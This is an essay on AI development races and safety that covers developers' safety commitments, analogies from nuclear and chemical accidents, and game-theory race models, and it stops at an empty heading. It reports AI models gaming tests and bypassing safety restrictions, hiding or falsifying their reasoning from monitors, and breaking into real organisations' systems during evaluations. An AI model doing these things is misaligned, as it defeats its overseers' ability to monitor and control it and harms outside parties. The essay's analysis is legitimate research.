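Anthropic's commitments had always depended partly on what its rivals did. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to any case where another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. The main change in 2026 was to the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it might weaken if others did not keep up. It now starts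 with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. In a stag hunt, the starting point could decide whether the companies all end up being careful or all rush.

Williams and Freund were mostly critical of the change at first, but they came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They still feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They welcomed Anthropic's new reports on the overall risk from its models, which it publishes every three to six months, and its new public list of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but the company has met at least one of them early.

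This is the only one of the four cases in which the company itself names competition as a cause. That explanation warrants some caution, because a company that wants to drop an expensive promise has good reason to blame its rivals. There is also no sign so far that the change led Anthropic to release a model it would otherwise have held back. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic suspended the general release of new advanced models to let its safety measures catch up.

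### What employees said in November 2026

Six days before that announcement, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to the article, many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

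The sources gave two technical reasons for their concern. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and a more capable model finds more ways to cheat, including by bypassing safety restrictions. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

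Employees with direct knowledge of what a release could mean said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had already delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

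Axios's sources include people with first-hand knowledge of the models, but they were anonymous, and Axios does not say how many employees it means by "many". They also described a fear about future decisions. When they spoke, both companies were holding back their strongest models rather than releasing them too early.

Fear about profit is not quite the same as fear about competition, although investors connect the two. AI shares fell within days of the company heads' call for a slower pace in September, when Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, argued that the market's reaction gave the companies a strong reason not to slow down, even if they sincerely believed they should.

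A developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it internally to compete, and customers and most outside testers can't see how it behaves there. If developers respond to pressure for caution mainly by delaying public releases, they might appear to slow down without becoming much safer.

### Safety work that pays for itself

Much safety work also improves the product, so developers don't simply trade safety against competitiveness. Customers want an AI system that does what they ask, doesn't invent facts and doesn't leak their data. For example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was sycophantic and promised to add a test for sycophancy. Running such a test before release would probably have been much less of a burden than the public embarrassment and emergency work that followed.

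Some safeguards also cost less per model when a company releases models more often. OpenAI notes in its framework that it can reuse many safeguards, so that most releases may need few new ones. Suppose a safeguard costs $12 million to develop and $1 million to adapt to each model. It would cost $13 million for a single release, but $2 million per release if the company made twelve. If competition led the company to release models more often, it would then spend less on safety per model, provided the old safeguard still worked on the new models.

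Anthropic's experience gives some support to the idea that a developer can add safeguards without falling behind its competitors. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. It later reported that it had managed this alone and at reasonable cost. About a year later it overtook OpenAI in revenue, which the safeguards clearly did not prevent, though they may not have helped.

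Automation can cut costs further. Anthropic had been paying rewards to hundreds of outside participants for finding ways past its biological weapons classifiers, and it built a system to do the same work. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to have the system match the participants' combined results by January 2027 and met that target in October 2026.

Safety work is most likely to be profitable when customers would notice a failure soon and blame the developer for it. It can lose money when customers like the less safe behaviour, as some ChatGPT users did. It also brings in little money when a failure would harm people other than the customer. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails gains nothing directly when it refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. Other companies have still introduced classifiers similar to Anthropic's, perhaps to protect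 their reputations or prepare for regulation, and perhaps also because they cared about the potential victims.

Some precautions are profitable only up to a point. Security against theft protects a developer's lead, because a thief would get a model that took billions to build without paying for it. But stopping the most capable states from stealing it may cost far more than the lead is worth. Monitoring during training also has some commercial value because it can catch cheating, and a model that learns to cheat may not learn to do the work. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, was trying to cheat on its assigned tasks. This benefit alone probably would not justify using 20 per cent more computing power on every training run.

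A company that cares only about profit will do the safety work that pays for itself, whether or not it has rivals. Competition therefore mainly threatens other safety work, which includes much of the protection against rare disasters and harm to outsiders. The companies' proposals fit this pattern. Anthropic recommends security against hostile states for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt it alone. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that any developer should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run.

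## Whether one developer's failure harms the others

The argument that a race harms every developer assumes that one company's accident also harms its rivals, even careful ones. A catastrophe would end everyone's business, for example by disabling the networks and data centres they all use, and a company's own care would not protect it from another's mistake. A smaller accident could make customers lose trust in the whole industry, or lead governments to impose rules on every company. Or the company responsible could bear the loss alone, paying damages and losing customers to its rivals, in which case a careful company might even hope that its rivals are careless.

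Older industries have had more large accidents than AI, and researchers have measured some of the effects on other companies.

### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no effect on health. The plant's owner, General Public Utilities, paid the most. The clean-up lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion, and the plant's other reactor, which was undamaged, stayed shut until 1985.

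The Three Mile Island accident also harmed other companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year and temporarily shut other reactors from the same manufacturer. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Electric Utility Stock Prices* (Hill and Schneeweis, 1983) found that share prices fell more for utilities that owned reactors than for those that did not. Utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors over the next few years, but the accident explains only part of this. Orders had already collapsed in the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected.

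In December 1979, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. They believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, a motive Rees (1994) summed up in the title of his book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*. Teams of the institute's own staff and employees of other utilities inspect each plant about every two years. The institute shares its grades with the heads of the member companies, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. This peer pressure did not always work. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result, until the federal regulator closed the plant in 1987 because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

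Industry figures show that unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. US reactors produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000. Both the institute's work and stricter federal rules contributed to these improvements.

It also had an advantage that AI developers lack. Most nuclear utilities served separate regions and did not compete for customers, so they could open their plants to one another at little commercial cost. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill pointed this out when it considered a similar body for oil companies.

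The law can also require companies to share a loss. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the United States must contribute. In 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, each operator could owe up to $5 million per reactor. The limit is now more than $150 million. Three Mile Island did not trigger these payments because insurers paid only about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

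The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan harmed companies that owned nuclear reactors in Germany, although they had not made the mistakes at Fukushima. Within months Germany had permanently closed eight of its 17 reactors and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest. In 2021 the German government agreed to pay four of the owners about €2.4 billion in compensation, so taxpayers took on some of the loss.

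### Chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 3,700 people by the official count, and several times as many by other estimates. Union Carbide settled the Indian government's claims for $470 million in 1989. Investors also expected other companies to suffer. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) found that the share prices of 47 other chemical companies fell after the leak. The fall was smaller for companies that had told investors more about their environmental record before the leak. In 1986 Congress passed a law requiring factories across the United States to report their releases of toxic chemicals.

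The US chemical industry's trade association adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used public data to compare members with non-members between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to take part. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme made members improve faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly than non-members. Because the association did not require outside inspections and had not expelled any company for breaking the code, a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without following the code.

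The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about 69 per cent. But in a companion study, they found that members' plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. One possible explanation is that a large accident damages the whole industry's reputation, while people mostly blame routine pollution on the factory responsible. Companies would then have more reason to help each other prevent accidents.

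Shared blame can also lead companies to protect their reputation instead of improving safety. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the industry's Responsible Care programme began. Investors may have been right to expect fewer accidents, but the evidence about pollution suggests that such a programme can reassure outsiders more than its members' conduct justifies.

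### Self-driving cars

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits, saying the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. The company cited the cost of expansion and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", so the crash was probably not the only cause.

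Its main competitor, Waymo, briefly faced more resistance. In February 2024 California's utilities regulator suspended Waymo's application to serve more of the state, but approved it on 1 March. Waymo's weekly rides rose from about 10,000 in May 2023 to 50,000 a year later and 150,000 by October 2024, when it also raised $5.6 billion from investors. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because Waymo was adding cars and cities. But any harm the crash did to Waymo was too small to show in these figures, and Waymo lost its closest rival in San Francisco.

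The public did not become more afraid either. In a yearly survey of US drivers by the motoring organisation AAA, 68 per cent said in early 2023 that they were afraid of fully self-driving cars, and 66 per cent said so in early 2024. By contrast, after one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the share of drivers too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 to 73 per cent, and Toyota and Nvidia suspended their own tests on public roads. In 2018 hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car or could compare one company with another. By late 2023 Waymo had its own safety record and many passengers, and California had accused Cruise of hiding evidence, which concerned the company's conduct rather than the technology.

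One company's failure can shrink the whole market, but it can also send customers to its rivals, so it harms them only if the general loss of trust is fairly large. Suppose three companies share a market worth 100, and the largest sells 40 while the others sell 30 each. The largest has an accident and loses half its customers, who divide equally between the other two. If the market stayed the same size, the other two would now sell 40 each. If the accident also put a tenth of all customers off the product, they would sell 36 each, still more than before. They would lose sales only if the market shrank by more than a quarter.

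### The breaches of 2026

Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. In six of them, its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Meta became the third major developer to disclose a breach during testing in early August. Irregular had set up that test too, and described the error as the same type.

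OpenAI's failure did not cause the other two, but it led Anthropic to look for a problem that already existed. This embarrassed Anthropic but probably made its later tests safer. Anthropic and Meta had used the same supplier, so both were exposed to the same kind of error. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most had caused no known harm outside testing, and some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. Still, when similar faults are so common, a developer will find it harder to present itself as the careful one, as Waymo could.

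OpenAI had several setbacks of its own. It paused some training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. In September, after further incidents, including a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users, it announced a pause in training its most capable models. It also delayed the launch of its newest model that month over safety concerns, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

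A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Hugging Face did not sue, but its chief executive asked for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models had done (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). That sum is about 1 per cent of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue.

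Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own breaches and a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In tests in July, the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by an Anthropic model and two by an OpenAI model. Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of models before release (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Both measures resulted from Anthropic's own failures, so neither shows that OpenAI's breach harmed a careful rival.

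Customers did not abandon OpenAI, whose revenue grew by almost half in the quarter of the first disclosures, much faster than in the quarter before. In an August survey of 162 companies, 33 per cent said they ran AI agents mainly on OpenAI's platform, compared with 24 per cent for Google's and 11 per cent for Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The survey was small, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Contracts may also have kept some customers from leaving, and the leak of users' images came only at the end of the quarter. But any loss of trust was too small to outweigh the appeal of OpenAI's new models and lower prices.

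Rivals had a chance to profit from OpenAI's delay. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in the same week, at first only for cyberdefence (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*), but the timing alone is weak evidence that Google won any customers because of the delay. A pause also gives competitors time to catch up, which may explain why one person quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) expected market pressure to affect how long the developers' new caution would last.

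Governments reacted more broadly than customers. On 30 September the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. This is the best sign so far that one company's accident can cause trouble for the industry, but both of the named companies had reported breaches. The evidence would be clearer if a developer with no breach had to bear a significant burden. The government's voluntary testing programme doesn't count, because President Trump ordered work on it in June, before the disclosures. Every developer will probably bear some of the cost of better testing, though. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes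 developers and security companies reconsidering how they test advanced models.

### What Americans think of AI

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while only 8 per cent said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In one of them, a September survey by Quinnipiac University, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

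The breaches don't account for all of this, because people also worry about their jobs, their electricity bills and their children's use of chatbots. The poll questions were also about AI as a whole, so the results can't show whether people would blame a careful company for a careless one's accident.

Distrust of this kind costs developers money only if it changes what people buy or what governments allow. Sales rose quickly in 2026 despite it, so the greater danger to developers is probably political. Legislators who respond to voters' fear of AI will usually write rules for all developers above a certain size, including careful ones with good records. But a careful company may not be worse off under such rules. If it already runs the required tests, complying adds little expense, and its rivals can no longer gain an advantage by skipping them.

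### What experts expect from competition

In late 2025, before these breaches, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. For most questions, each expert assessed only the risks they knew about. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

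The experts expected competition to be among the most severe risks if companies and governments took no new precautions. They gave it an average score of 3.49 out of 5, the same as for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that it would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

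With practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate for competition fell to 7 per cent. The estimate for the concentration of power started at about the same level, 18 per cent, but fell only to 11 per cent. This suggests the experts thought competition was easier to deal with, although they may have had different precautions in mind.

The percentages may well be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. The experts' ratings of who would suffer are more relevant here. For nearly every risk, they considered AI users and the wider public highly or extremely vulnerable. They rated developers moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly because of lawsuits, damage to their reputation and regulation.

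Saeri and colleagues conclude that a developer that slows down bears the losses, while the safety benefits go to society at large. That is a good argument for regulation, but it does not show that developers would gain from restraint. A catastrophe as the study defines it would not necessarily ruin them either. Anthropic and OpenAI together would take in more than $100 billion in a year at their third-quarter rate, so the industry could survive an accident that cost other people that much.

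### Which harms support the premise

A catastrophe that ended every developer's business would fully support the premise that one developer's failure harms the others, because even a careful developer could not avoid the loss or profit from it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that without a slowdown, AI could within six to 12 months be capable of directing a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Every developer sells its models over the internet, so such an event would hurt them all, whoever caused it. Nothing like this has happened, so the evidence for this kind of harm consists of forecasts.

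One developer's failure can harm the others through lost trust and new regulation if outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, or if governments restrict them all regardless, as Germany did with its nuclear operators after Fukushima. The harm to the careful companies must also exceed whatever they gain from the culprit's troubles. The breaches of 2026 had not clearly met that condition by December.

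The losses a developer suffers from its own failure are not evidence that the failure harms other developers. Lawsuits, lost customers and pauses in its own work may persuade that company to take more care, but they give its rivals no reason to slow down too. If most AI accidents hurt mainly the company responsible, as Cruise's did, racing may still be wasteful and dangerous to the public, but a careful developer could come out ahead.

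## Models and experiments on choosing speed over safety

A developer may risk a catastrophe to win the race, even if that catastrophe would ruin it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how much risk rational competitors would take in that position. Other researchers have since studied races in which an accident hurts only the company responsible, and have paid people to play these races as games.

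### A race to build the first powerful AI

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 causes a disaster 30 per cent of the time.

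A team that wins without a disaster gets 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival wins without a disaster, each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hatred. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extend the model to profit-sharing pledges and point out that losing matters less when the advantage of being first is small.

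Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its average payoff would then be about *s* − Δ too. If it stays behind, its average payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

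The parameter *μ* sets how much capability matters compared with taking risks. When *μ* is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable, and in the only equilibrium none of them takes any precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster that Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give when *μ* is 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
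|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, disaster becomes more likely with more teams and more enmity between them. The researchers were surprised to find that more information also raises the risk. If a team knows nothing about its position, cutting safety slightly improves its chance of winning but makes victory slightly more dangerous, and with two teams the tradeoff is not worthwhile. A team that knows its position can cut safety when it needs to.

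Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely with more teams. If *μ* is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. More information can also lower the risk when *μ* and enmity are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if each also knows the other's.

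In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research was close to the model's no-information case, because nobody could tell how hard AI was or which methods would work. Public test scores now let the leading developers compare themselves with their rivals, although no developer can see everything its rivals can do, because some models are unreleased. Secrecy would reduce the risk in most versions of the model, but Armstrong and colleagues concede that it also makes trust harder to build, and companies in a stag hunt need that trust.

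Racing makes these teams worse off without changing who wins, since the most capable team would also come first if they all chose complete safety. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, racing lowers the leader's expected utility from 1 to 0.6 and each loser's from 0.5 to 0.3. Racing leaves the losers no worse off only when enmity is 1, because they then get nothing either way.

This result depends on the assumptions that the only disadvantage of safety is falling behind in the race and that a disaster ruins every team equally. Bova and colleagues suggest that the second assumption could hold if a disaster led to a complete ban on the technology. The AI accidents of 2026 did not come close to causing such a ban. We can therefore use the model to estimate how dangerous a race would be if developers shared the harm, but not to determine whether they do.

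### The Safe or Unsafe game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which carelessness endangers only the careless company. Two companies compete over *W* rounds of development. In each round they share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speed. A safe company moves at speed 1 and pays *c* for its precautions. An unsafe company pays nothing for precautions and moves at a higher speed, *s*. The first to finish takes a prize *B*, and companies that finish together split it. A company that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

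*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives the payoffs in their simplest form. Each cell shows a company's average earnings per round.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is safe** | *B*/2*W* + *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| **Company is unsafe** | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)) | (1 − *p*)(*sB*/2*W* + *b*/2) |

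Suppose the market is worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1, an unsafe company moves one and a half times as fast, and the prize comes to 10 for each round of a safe race. Two safe companies each earn 5 per round from the prize and 2 from the market, and pay 1 for precautions, which leaves 6. Two unsafe companies finish in two thirds of the time, so each earns 7.5 per round from the prize and 2 from the market, for a total of 9.5. They keep this only if they avoid a setback, so whether they do better than the safe companies depends on how likely a setback is.

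| Risk of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 7.6 | 13.92 | 0.6 | Deadlock |
| 40% | 6 | 5.7 | 10.44 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 6 | 2.85 | 5.22 | 0.6 | Stag hunt |

With these numbers, both companies gain from racing until the risk reaches about 37 per cent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma between about 37 and 66 per cent, and a stag hunt between about 66 and 94 per cent. Above about 94 per cent, safety is the better choice whatever the rival does.

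Han and colleagues then used evolutionary game theory to model a large population of companies that tend to copy whoever is earning more and need not work out the best strategy. Unsafe play can spread even in a stag hunt. At a risk of 70 per cent, a company that thinks its rival has a 50 per cent chance of being safe can expect a payoff of 3.3 from being safe and about 4 from being unsafe. Being safe would have the higher expected payoff only if the company were at least 74 per cent sure its rival would be safe.

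When the final prize is far larger than the income along the way, joint safety is better for the companies if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but the population settles on safety only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). For companies that can go one and a half times as fast by being unsafe, those thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, and argue that regulators should enforce safety only there. At lower risks, enforcement would cost the companies money, and at higher risks they would choose safety anyway.

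More competitors widen the dilemma zone. With five companies, its upper limit rises from 78 to 94 per cent, because a single unsafe company can take the prize from all the others. Most of Armstrong and colleagues' results agree with this, as does a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. According to Gan, a more fragmented industry in that model puts more of its resources into speed.

How often companies play unsafe also depends on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated the game on networks where a few companies had many competitors and most had only a few. Unsafe play was much less common than when every company competed with every other. A regular grid, on which each company had the same number of competitors, made almost no difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all compete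 directly with one another, so the version where every company competes with every other, which has the larger dilemma zone, probably describes them better.

### How the game counts time and harm

The game's result that companies can gain from racing depends on measuring payoffs as averages per round. A company that reaches the same prize in two thirds of the time therefore appears to earn 50% more from it.

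If only total earnings matter and safe companies take 100 rounds to finish the race, two safe companies earn 600 each. Two unsafe companies earn 633 each before any setbacks, so joint safety is better at any risk above about 5 per cent, instead of above 37 per cent. At a risk of 20 per cent, the game is now a prisoner's dilemma instead of Deadlock. At low risks, therefore, whether racing harms the companies depends mainly on whether they all gain by reaching the prize sooner, as they might if they could use the time saved to start on another product.

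In the basic game, an unsafe company that has a setback loses everything, while its rival loses nothing. A safe company earns only 0.6 against an unsafe one because it loses the race. Like the contest for a fixed prize, the game can still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the joint loss may be small. When the risk of a setback is 40 per cent, two unsafe companies earn just 5 per cent less than two safe ones.

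Han and colleagues also tried a version in which an unsafe company's setback takes away some or all of its safe rival's earnings. With a large final prize this changed little, because a company that has lost the race has little left to lose. But they did not model one unsafe company's accident ruining another unsafe company. If it did, and the two accidents were independent, each company would keep its earnings only if both avoided an accident. Joint unsafe play at a risk of 40 per cent would then pay 9.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 3.4. Racing would leave each company with 43 per cent less than it could have earned.

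If the final prize is very far away, companies may choose safety even when they would earn more by working unsafely. Income from each round then matters most, and a company can do well by starting safe and then copying its rival's last move. With the numbers used above, and nobody checking for unsafe work, such companies can displace unsafe ones once the risk passes 25 per cent, although two unsafe companies would earn more than two safe ones until the risk reached 50 per cent. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in such cases to increase social welfare, but they measure welfare by the companies' average payoff, which leaves out any harm to the public.

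Monitoring also helps more when the prize is far away. In the full version of the game, an unsafe company may be caught in any round, and if caught it sells nothing in that round. This can deter a company that depends on its current sales, but it hardly matters to one that expects to win an enormous prize soon. Developers in 2026 resembled both kinds of company in some ways. As in the long race, they earned billions of dollars each quarter from leads that they had to keep renewing. Anthropic's expectation that AI will speed up AI research resembles the short race.

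Companies may also be able to discipline each other. In a model by Han and colleagues, a safe company can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, but doing so also slows the safe company. If the penalty is large enough to stop the rival completely, safe play wins throughout the dilemma zone. Penalties can also hold back useful work where the risk is low. Rewarding safe companies with help that speeds them up avoids that problem.

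### An experiment with people

Domingos and Han tested a similar game on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant ran an imaginary company against one anonymous rival and could see both companies' previous choices, earnings and progress. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. If a participant chose the unsafe option in a round while the rival chose the safe one, the participant earned 2.4 points and the rival earned 0.6.

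The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The leader at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. Only a winner or tied player could suffer a setback, which took away everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

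Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each. The table compares that with always being unsafe and shows what participants did from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Expected points each if both are always unsafe | Share of choices that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 7 | 56% |

Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60 and 90 per cent risk groups, and they found practically no difference between them. They added the 10 per cent risk group after seeing the first results. Its members acted unsafely about 8 percentage points more often, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. But 69 per cent of them came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent risk group and 43 per cent of the 90 per cent risk group. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics,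 they found no statistically significant difference between any of the groups.

Participants' general attitude to risk also did not predict how they acted in the race. Before it began, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a risky gamble with a higher possible reward. Those who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to act unsafely.

Domingos and Han found little effect of risk. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals. If a rival had just been unsafe, a player's odds of being unsafe in the next round were about 2.4 times as high. For someone who would otherwise be unsafe half the time, that means about 70 per cent of the time. However, in an analysis that allowed for each pair's general level of unsafe play, the effect was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore reflect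 pairs in which both players tended to be unsafe anyway.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, after a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about 34 per cent higher odds of being unsafe in the next round. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and was not significant when Domingos and Han left out players' first-round choices. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe. The effect of position is hard to separate from habit, because being unsafe puts a player ahead.

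The rules explain why joint safety was fragile. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player facing a rival who is always safe can win the whole prize by half a step by playing a single unsafe round. That round creates a 10 per cent chance of a setback, but the player can then expect about 99 points instead of 59. A tiny lead at the end is worth as much as a huge one in this game. The same would be true of AI development if one developer could gain a permanent advantage by reaching some capability slightly before the others, but so far small leads have brought no such advantage.

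Because every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. People playing alone might also have chosen the option that paid more in each round. Finding out would require a group without rivals that faced the same risks and rewards.

### Language models in the same game

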